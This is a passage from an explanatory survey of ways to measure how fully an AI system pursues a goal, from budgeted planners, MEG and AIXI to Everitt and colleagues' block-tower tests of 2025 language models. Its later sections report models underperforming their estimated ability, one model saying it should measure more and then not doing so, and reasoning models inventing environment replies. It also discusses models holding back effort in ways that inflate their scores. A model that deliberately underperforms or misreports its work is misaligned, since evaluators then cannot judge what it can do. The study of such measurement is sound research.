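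They also tried swapping activations between runs where the model or the goal was in a different position. Swapping one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but swapping all layers together always did. So nobody has yet shown that the model chooses its moves using the map the probe recovers.

The idea behind the experiment is still good. It would answer Shah's objection about the unfamiliar fruit, because a planner that uses the person's own beliefs would try the fruit too.

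Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on its "low" reasoning setting because at higher settings it would not finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments). The model's decline on hard grids may therefore partly reflect how little it reasoned. A* always searches until it has the answer, so comparing the model with A* can't show whether the model reasoned too little or reasoned badly.

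### A planner with a limited budget

Tan Zhi-Xuan's alternative to focus does make this distinction. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe an actor that plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

1. The actor draws a random search budget, the number of states it may examine before it must stop. In most of their tests the average was 38.
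2. It runs a noisy version of A*, which picks the next state to examine with probability proportional to $\exp(-f(s)/\gamma)$. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more often the search wanders off.
3. When the budget runs out, the actor follows the partial plan that leads to the last state it picked.
4. It plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The budget represents effort and the search heuristic represents skill. Suppose there is almost no noise and the mouse's heuristic is the Manhattan distance, which ignores the blocked cell in the middle. With a budget of one state, the mouse examines only its starting cell, finds that right and up look equally good, and moves up half the time. A budget of four states is always enough for it to find the cheese. A more skilled mouse, whose heuristic is the true distance through the maze, needs a budget of only one state to move right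 every time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used this model for goal recognition. Their program keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the actor has gone beyond it, so it never has to calculate a complete policy for each goal. It gives more weight to hypotheses that match what the actor does.

They compared it with a recogniser that tries to calculate the value of every action for every goal and assumes the actor makes random errors in its choices. In a maze with locked doors, keys and three gems, this value-based recogniser sampled 250,000 states and did no better than chance. The budgeted planner visited about 2,100 states and, three quarters of the way along the paths, ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. In a model of attacks on computer servers with 20 possible goals, the budgeted planner scored 87% and the value-based recogniser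 5%. In a taxi task with only 125 states, where the value-based recogniser could finish its calculations, it scored 92% and the budgeted planner 67%.

Most of this gap comes from computation. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the rival method advance information about which states the actors would visit, it scored 80% in the gem maze and 100% on the server attacks. Their own model also had an advantage because it had generated the non-optimal paths in the tests.

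Failed plans give better evidence that the model resembles real planning. In the gem maze, one actor uses its only key on the first door in front of the blue gem and can then never reach the gem. An exact planner with that goal would not do this, but a planner with a short search easily could, since opening the door brings it closer to the gem. The budgeted recogniser correctly inferred that the goal was the blue gem, while the rival inferred the red one. Eight people also judged ten such paths, most of them inefficient or failed. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the budgeted recogniser's and at 0.51 with the rival's. The sample is small and the correlations measure agreement with human judgement, but the difference is large.

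The reviewers of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (NeurIPS 2020) worried mainly that the method assumes a predictable environment and a known planning strategy, according to the meta-review. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded by testing it on actors that planned differently from the model. On paths from five human volunteers, accuracy was 79% in the gem maze, compared with 73% for actors that matched the model. In a word-building task, it was 73%, compared with 87%. The reviewers welcomed the new results but found them hard to evaluate in a short reply.

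One mismatch matters a great deal for measuring pursuit. When the actors in the word-building task used a much cruder search heuristic than the recogniser assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the difficulty of interpreting very random behaviour. But those actors were trying to spell a word just as the others were, and their lack of skill made their goal hard to recognise.

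Nobody has turned the budgeted planner into a measure of goal-directedness. The natural way would be to estimate the budget that best explains a system's behaviour and treat it as the system's effort. But different budgets can explain the same behaviour. A skilled mouse with a budget of one and a crude mouse with a budget of four both go right every time, so the search heuristic would have to be inferred from other evidence. If the person measuring can choose the heuristic freely, they can pick one that wrongly places the cheese on the left, and any movement to the left will then count as devoted pursuit of cheese. Shah's objection about freely chosen learning algorithms applies here too.

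### A planner that makes random errors

MacDermott and colleagues keep the planner's full calculation but add randomness to its choices, so that imperfect agents can also count as pursuing goals. To assume as little as possible about the agents' mistakes, they follow the principle of maximum entropy and choose the most random probabilities consistent with their only assumption, which is that the system achieves some level $u$ of expected utility. Here a utility function $U$ assigns numbers to outcomes, as a reward function does.

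For a single decision $d$, this means choosing the probabilities $\pi(d)$ that maximise the entropy $-\sum_d\pi(d)\log\pi(d)$ while keeping $\sum_d\pi(d)U(d)=u$ and $\sum_d\pi(d)=1$. With a multiplier $\beta$ for the first constraint and $\lambda$ for the second, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\log\pi(d)-1+\beta U(d)+\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_\beta(d)=\frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

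The result is a soft-optimal (Boltzmann) policy with rationality parameter $\beta$. At $\beta=0$, all actions are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the policy makes fewer mistakes, and those that lose more utility become rare sooner. In the limit, the policy is optimal. Each level of expected utility has its own $\beta$, so the family covers every degree of competence.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the success of the best-fitting member of this family at predicting the system's actions, compared with random guessing:

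$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The mouse in the corridor heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. A soft-optimal mouse heads for the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which is 0.8 when $\beta=\ln 2$. The average log-probability of its predictions is then $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$, compared with $\ln0.5\approx-0.69$ for predicting each direction with probability 0.5. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, $\beta$ goes to infinity, the predictions become certain, and the score is $0-(-0.69)=0.69$ nats.

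Fitting $\beta$ also keeps the choice of units from affecting the score. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, as in some earlier methods, doubling the numbers to 2 and −2 would make the mouse look more goal-directed, even though its preferences were the same. When $\beta$ is fitted, its best value halves to offset the doubling, so the score doesn't change.

When a task takes many steps, the value of a move depends on what happens afterwards. Ordinary planning backwards from the cheese gives each cell the value of its best next move. Soft value iteration uses a soft maximum over all the next moves instead:

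$$Q_t(s,d)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{d'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',d')}\right]$$

If two next moves are worth 1 and 0, their soft maximum is 1.31 at $\beta=1$ and 1.00 at $\beta=10$. The soft maximum can exceed the value of the better move because the method also adds a bonus for randomness. The soft-optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$.

To find the right $\beta$, the algorithm starts from any value, computes this policy and compares its expected utility with the real system's. It raises $\beta$ if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. The predictive score has a single peak, so repeating these steps leads to it.

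$\beta$ can be negative, so a policy that minimises the utility can score as high as one that maximises it. For a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, $\beta$ goes to minus infinity, the predictions again become certain, and the score is 0.69. The optional minus sign would apply whenever the system does worse than random behaviour.

### The cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which the agent must cross from the top left to the top right without going over a cliff along the top edge. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. The optimal policy scored 37.8 nats with a one-square goal, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats with goals of two, three and four squares. A larger goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence of pursuit.

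They also had the agent choose a random action one time in ten, and its score dropped from 37.8 to 2.4. In the corridor, a mouse that chooses at random equally often and otherwise heads for the cheese drops only from 0.69 to 0.49. The score probably collapses in CliffWorld because the agent's random moves are just as common beside the cliff, where a mistake can be serious, as anywhere else. A soft-optimal policy makes serious mistakes often only if $\beta$ is low, and then it also makes many minor mistakes that the agent doesn't. So an agent can choose the optimal action more than nine times out of ten and still lose 94% of its score, because its serious mistakes are no rarer than its minor ones.

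The measure can also work when the goal is unknown. A neural network then represents the utility of each square, and the algorithm adjusts it to predict the agent as well as possible. When the agent made one choice in ten at random, it scored 26.1 nats, so a different utility function explained its behaviour far better than its real one did. When the goal was four squares wide, the score stayed at 35.4, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares and a goal made up of only those squares predicts it better than the full goal does.

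Rajcic and Søgaard describe the general problem as one of granularity. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to tell such goals apart. MEG does distinguish between them, but when the behaviour fits both a narrow goal and a broader one, it favours the narrow one because success at it is less likely to be luck.

### The price of a correct model

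All these planners depend on knowing how the environment works. To use MEG, the researcher must be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding most of the grid until the model came near. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading OpenAI model in late 2025, backtracked needlessly. The researchers had to give up on the experiment because they could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or were pursuing the goal weakly.

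The computation needed for exact planning rises quickly with the size of the problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG may be intractable in large environments, and they tested it only in small ones. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a second agent makes planning much harder. They imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If the first mouse sees the second walk away from it, the first has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the second's best move depends on what the first will conclude. The planner then has to solve a game, and known methods take exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. This objection holds when each mouse adapts to the other, but if the second mouse has fixed habits, the planner can treat it as part of the maze.

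The score also depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. Every deterministic policy has maximum goal-directedness towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be pointless. Two policies that differ only in their first move can also end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues reply that a score reflects only the evidence from certain variables in certain conditions, and that a low score does not prove that a system has no goal. They suggest that testing a system after deliberate changes to its environment might distinguish real goals from accidental ones.

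### Mistakes that are not random

Although soft-optimal policies cover every level of competence, a less competent system still gets a lower score. Suppose an injured mouse in the corridor wants the cheese but can only turn right. It gets the cheese half the time and scores zero, the same as a mouse that doesn't care about the cheese. Now suppose another mouse wants the cheese, but its sense of smell is reversed, so it always mistakes which side the cheese is on and goes to the wrong one. It scores 0.69, or −0.69 with the optional minus sign, and neither score fits a mouse that is trying to get the cheese.

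Methods for inferring what people want from their choices have the same weakness. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a 2026 paper on training AI systems with human feedback, points out that a fixed $\beta$ treats people's mistakes as uniform noise rather than systematic bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people with known biases to measure the effect of such errors. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward because a second one was too far away for it to consider. A program that assumed a soft-optimal policy would conclude that the distant reward could not be much better than the near one. In their tests, such assumptions could produce worse guesses about what the person wanted than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Assuming the right kind of bias often gave much better guesses, even when the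 assumed strength was wrong.

Chan and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 10, however, which may have made the results worse. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated $\beta$ from tasks with known rewards. This improved guesses about the reward even for people with systematic biases, and the serious errors came from setting $\beta$ too high. MEG fits $\beta$ to the system, so it should avoid the worst of these errors. But when a system is biased, the fit lowers $\beta$, as if the system were more random than it is. This does little harm when inferring which goal a system has, but when measuring how strongly the system pursues that goal, it counts the bias as a lack of pursuit.

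Distance causes a related distortion. Suppose a noisy mouse can step either towards the cheese or away from it, with the discount of 0.9 and the $\beta$ of 5 that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the rival recogniser in the gem maze. If the cheese is one step away, the two moves are worth 1 and 0.81, and the mouse steps towards the cheese 72% of the time. If the cheese is ten steps away, the moves are worth about 0.39 and 0.31, and the mouse steps towards it only 59% of the time. The rival recogniser therefore treated steps towards a distant gem as weak evidence that the actor wanted it, and early on it favoured the wrong gem.

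*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper on how AI systems should learn what people value, accepts that soft-optimal policies are useful and have a principled justification. It notes that other models of noisy choice are also plausible, such as one in which the value of each option varies at random and the agent always picks the highest. It also calls for richer models of limited rationality, because people's actual limits affect what their behaviour reveals.

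Richer models need a safeguard when they are used to measure pursuit. A planner with a reversed sense of smell predicts the mistaken mouse's behaviour perfectly, so the mouse rightly gets full marks. But someone who can add any limit to the planner can give any behaviour full marks. Evidence for the limits therefore has to come from something other than the behaviour being measured, such as a probe of the system's internal map or the separate ability tests that Everitt and colleagues use.

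## The case for idealised optimisers, with and without limits

A planner needs a map of its environment, and someone has to decide how far it searches and which mistakes it makes. The purest kind of idealised optimiser needs neither the map nor those decisions, because it learns about its environment from observation and can use unlimited computation. Other versions add limits, such as the speed and memory of a particular computer or the abilities a system already has.

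### Reward in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the best-known measure based on an unlimited ideal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they measure it with a single sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple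 environments count most.

The cap on total reward replaces the discount factor. An agent with the mouse's discount of 0.9 looks only about ten moves ahead, and Legg and Hutter argue that for every such horizon, some task needs a longer one.

The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is:

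1. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
2. After each observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation badly lose weight.
3. It works through every possible future under every hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose AIXI controls the mouse in the corridor and has found the cheese on the right five times. "Always on the right" and "on the right five times, then always on the left" both fit the evidence. If the second hypothesis takes five more bits to write down, AIXI treats it as 32 times less likely and goes right again.

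AIXI can be wrong, and Legg and Hutter use an example to explain why this is not a flaw. A man offers twenty $10 notes one at a time to anyone who says "yes". By the thirteenth round any intelligent player will be saying "yes", but in that round the man shoots players who do. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. Similarly, someone scored against AIXI would presumably not be marked down for tasting Shah's bitter fruit, but would be if scored against a planner with a perfect map.

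Universal intelligence adds up an agent's success across all environments, so it does not measure how fully the agent pursues a particular goal. On this measure, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions earned reward. AlphaGo would also rank very low, however fully it pursued winning at Go. To measure pursuit, we would instead tie the reward to one goal and check how close a system's choices come to AIXI's.

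### An ideal that nobody can run

No program can work out Kolmogorov complexity for every input, so nobody can run AIXI or calculate an exact universal intelligence score. Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing the definition of intelligence from tests for it, and they compare intelligence with randomness. In the standard definition, an infinite sequence is random if it has no pattern that would allow significant compression, and nobody can check for every possible pattern. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept in its strongest form and keep improving the tests.

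The same argument applies to pursuit. If full pursuit of winning at Go means whatever current learning algorithms produce, its meaning changed between 2016 and the arrival of AlphaZero. An ideal defined by its results stays the same when algorithms improve. It also doesn't require a list of acceptable algorithms, which Shimi never managed to draw up.

Still, a measure has to produce scores, so Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents in a sample of environments generated by random programs. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness concede that the original measure is "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly" and address how to approximate it.

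For a single goal, finding a better policy proves that a system falls short of the ideal, but the system may still fall short even if no one finds a better policy. If the environment is fully known, AIXI has nothing to infer and the ideal becomes an exact planner, which is practical to run if the environment is small.

### The trouble with priors

AIXI's prior (its starting weights) depends on a reference machine, the universal computer whose programs define complexity. Switching to another machine changes each complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter knew that a switch could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

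Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be drastic. Take any policy that a computer can follow, such as sitting still. Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves normally while the agent sits still but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Mix this environment with the ordinary prior $\xi$:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

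With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent is about 91% confident that moving leads to permanent punishment. It never learns otherwise, because both parts of the mixture predict the same observations while it sits still. A move can yield reward only if the ordinary prior is right, so its expected value is at most about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore sits still as long as it expects more than 0.1 from sitting still.

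Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a game of predicting binary digits, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets a third of them right, when random guessing would get half. The Legg-Hutter score is just as easy to manipulate through the choice of reference machine. On some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, and on others an ordinary AIXI scores close to zero.

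The obvious remedy is to require a simple reference machine. Leike and Hutter calculated that running ordinary programs on a dogmatic machine takes only about four extra bits when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Translation in the other direction can take many more, because the translator has to contain the dogma. A limit on complexity could therefore exclude a dogma as elaborate as a Go program, but it would hardly exclude "sit still", which is about as short as a program can be. Complexity also has to be measured relative to some machine, and that machine still has to be chosen. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find the most natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

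Another remedy for bad priors is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever reference machine defines its prior. But this agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap, because even very poor rewards are the best available once it cannot escape.

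These results matter less when the environment is known, because the prior then has no effect. When the environment is unknown, "whatever AIXI would do" does not specify a behaviour until someone chooses a prior, and under a poorly chosen one, a mouse that never moves can count as pursuing cheese perfectly. Choosing a prior raises much the same difficulty as choosing a learning algorithm did for Shimi.

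### Fitting a goal to any behaviour

Another objection applies when nobody has specified the goal in advance. Shah argued in his posts on goal-directed behaviour that anything a system does maximises some utility function. For example, a mouse that wanders at random is an ideal optimiser of the utility function that assigns 1 to the exact path it took and 0 to all others. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, scores behaviour against a given utility function, so it does not by itself exclude contrived ones.

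Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, excludes them by charging for complexity. Her measure of agency asks whether a system's behaviour is harder to match than its goal is to describe:

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,\zeta}\Big[\min_{\pi'\succeq\pi}K(\pi')-K(U)-D(\zeta)\Big]$$

Here $U$ is a utility function and $\zeta$ is a set of beliefs about the environment. Among all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ under $U$ and $\zeta$, the minimum picks the one with the shortest program. $D(\zeta)$ measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard simplicity prior, so dogmatic beliefs also lower the score.

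The first term measures how few policies do as well as the system. If policies are drawn at random, with each extra bit of program halving the probability, and doing as well as the system takes at least 30 bits, then roughly one draw in a billion will do as well. If the goal takes 10 bits to state and the beliefs are standard, the system scores 30 − 10 = 20. The wandering mouse scores around zero, because its utility function must contain the whole path and so is about as long as its policy. Changing the reference machine shifts the score by at most a constant, but that constant can be much larger than the score of something as simple as the mouse.

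However, program length alone would give AlphaGo almost no credit. Go is a finite game, so a short program that tries every line of play would win whenever winning is possible, if it had unlimited time. Kosoy therefore has a second version that also penalises running time and memory use. This version gives credit for playing well with reasonable resources, but someone has to choose how large the penalties are. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes its own definition as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's, with sparse rewards in place of simple ones.

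Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also start from description length, but they compare two explanations of the same behaviour. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes nearly optimal behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all agents, and $M_d$ is the same for devices. The ideal agents in the full theory are versions of AIXI, and inferring their goals means running AIXI backwards.

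Examples borrowed from Dennett illustrate the idea. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than saying that it wants to reach the ground, which does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's network, even without its tree search, is easier to describe as wanting to win at Go than as a huge list of numbers.

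Orseau and colleagues tested a small version on a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and an agent took the best move except for some fraction of errors, with all error rates equally likely in advance. A device chose its move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The table gives the surprise of each path (the negative logarithm of its probability) under both explanations, and lower surprise indicates the better explanation.

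| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The change of balloon counts as agency only because the model allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. When agents couldn't switch goals, the agent explanation had a surprise of 92.1, which was worse than the competing explanation's.

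The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives odds of almost 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, while the perfect route to the magenta balloon gives only about 940 to 1, because the clumsy route is longer and provides more evidence. The probability therefore indicates how sure an observer should be that a system has one of these goals, not how fully the system pursues it.

This method also has a problem when computation is unlimited. If devices include all possible programs, some of them are planners, and describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that penalises slow programs. But that prior does not penalise the planning in agent explanations, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on complicated goals, though they do not derive the factor of two from a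 deeper principle.

Idealised optimisers with unlimited computation have a more basic weakness as benchmarks for how hard a system tries. Comparing AlphaGo's moves with those of AIXI or an exact planner would reveal AlphaGo's mistakes, but not whether it could have avoided them.

### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a particular machine can run:

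$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,E)$$

$L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on that machine in the environments $E$. $V$ takes deliberation time into account, because a program that thinks until the cheese has gone loses utility. Unlike an ideal agent without limits, which always chooses the best action, a bounded-optimal agent may choose poor actions, provided that no other program on the same machine would do better overall.

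Suppose a mouse in the ring-shaped maze can store only one rule of the form "try this move, and if a wall blocks it, try that one". The rule "right, otherwise up" takes the mouse from the bottom left corner to the cheese in three moves, which is optimal for that start. If the mouse may start in any of the seven cells without cheese, it reaches the cheese from three of them and gets stuck in the top right corner from the other four. No rule of this form does better, so the mouse is still bounded-optimal despite these failures.

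Legg and Hutter regard such limits as either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if every real machine has limits, nobody needs to mention them, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that its programs were intelligent. They also argue that people would not call a rat with human-level learning more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is reasonable for intelligence, but whether people are trying their best depends on what they are able to do.

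Bounded optimality also does not quite capture whether a system is holding back, because it takes the hardware as given but not the program. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo while running on far fewer chips, so AlphaGo was a long way from the best program for its hardware. This is no evidence that AlphaGo was holding back, because its developers had not found a better program. The capability ceiling sets a lower standard by taking the system's existing abilities as given.

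### Scoring a system against its own ceiling

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. For a policy $\pi$ with relevant capabilities $c$, the score compares its expected total reward $J(\pi)$ with the capability ceiling $J_c$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J_c-J(\pi_0)},\qquad J_c=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}J(\pi')$$

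The numerator is how much better the system does than a random policy $\pi_0$. The denominator is how much better than $\pi_0$ it could have done by fully using its capabilities, where $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with that level of capability. A system at its ceiling scores 1, one that does as well as chance scores 0, and one that does worse than chance scores below 0. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the ceiling.

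The formula leaves some cases without a score. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, so its best behaviour is indistinguishable from its random behaviour. They think the capability-relative approach could in theory deal with such cases, but strictly the stone's score is zero divided by zero. The same is true of an injured mouse that can only turn right. The predictive measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives this mouse a zero. Giving it no score seems fairer, because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence either way.

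Everitt and colleagues estimate the ceiling by breaking a task into subtasks, testing the model on each one separately, and simulating what it would achieve if it performed as well on the whole task. Their tasks involve three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
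| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Find such a division and build it, despite disruptions | The same three, and building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights | All five |

In the last two tasks, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply has a 20% chance of coming with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm. The model can take any number of readings.

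For the information-gathering task, the simulation goes as follows:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when estimating heights was its only task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and record their true combined height, which is a sample of the ceiling.
4. Record the combined height of two randomly chosen blocks as a sample of the random baseline.
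5. Repeat 10,000 times and average.

Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm high. The tallest two-block tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. If a model's usual errors in judging height would lead to towers averaging 16.9 cm, and its actual towers average 16.6 cm, it scores 0.6 divided by 0.9, or about 0.67. A model that misjudges heights could therefore score 1 without averaging 17 cm.

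The simulations for the other tasks add more steps. For cognitive effort, the program draws the number of divisions the model managed to list, generates that many at random, adds the model's typical errors in evaluating them, and picks the one that seems best. It then applies the model's typical errors in choosing.

### What the spring 2025 models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, for each number of blocks. They also tried models trained to reason at length, the kind that later came to dominate, but the scores exclude them because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

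Most of the models performed below their ceilings, especially when they had to gather information, and all of them took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks. On the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking them. The towers were not the best available.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the shortfall was too small to be sure. No model performed perfectly on the plan-and-execute task, but these two scored very high on it because they built as well as they had when building was the whole task. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement but did no better than other models on the full task. An ordinary performance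 measure would not have shown this difference.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also had them build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, and recorded how high they built on average, which depends on whether they start again after the collapse. The order was again similar, except for the Gemini models. This suggests a stable trait, although all the tests involve blocks and several share subtasks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

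They also tried encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, mainly with five blocks. They report that the encouraged model was still far below its ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with their other statement that this model's shortfall on the task was too small to be certain of.

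### Do subtasks reveal full ability?

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on small tasks. If it also underperforms on the subtasks, the estimated ceiling is too low and the score is too high. A model that takes three measurements whenever it could take thirty would score close to 1 on information gathering, because it would measure too little in both the subtask and the full task.

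The height-estimation results seem to reflect effort as well as ability. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings and submitted an answer that was 0.2 cm too low, although it could have gone on measuring. Everitt and colleagues use the number of measurements in this subtask as a separate indicator of goal-directedness, like psychological tests that record how long people persist as the rewards shrink. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally took more measurements, with one exception. The true ceilings on ability are therefore probably higher than the estimates, and the least persistent models may have the most inflated scores.

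Everitt and colleagues reply that the subtasks only need to demand less effort than the full task. They argue that if the subtasks didn't, models would either reach their estimated ceilings or fall short only because long conversations make them worse. To test whether conversation length was the cause, they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash did not in some settings. Conversation length therefore explains little of the gap for these models, but the test doesn't show how much effort they held back on the subtasks.

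Errors in the other direction are also possible. A model may have every ability on the list and still fail because it doesn't see how to combine them, which is poor planning rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Judging by the logs, this seems to have been rare, but for three of the four tasks the researchers had to hint that a first idea might not be the best. Taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In another published run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest. It built the best possible tower with an average of 2.5 measurements per block. Everitt and colleagues point out that most models took fewer measurements but got worse results.

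They also left out runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened mainly with the smaller models. If some of those runs failed because the model gave up or drifted, leaving them out raised its score.

A model with a low score may also still have goals, because the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Companies train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and measuring a block thirty times conflicts with both. Everitt and colleagues compare this with people and animals, which always weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy.

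### Finding the ceiling by training

The best result under any prompt is also a lower bound on the ceiling. If encouragement makes Gemini 2.0 Flash build taller towers, it was already able to build them. Training could raise the bound further. A researcher would copy the model, train the copy on the tower task with height as the reward, and use the copy's performance as the estimate. If the copy soon starts measuring each block ten times, the original could probably have done so too, since it already knew the command and could calculate an average.

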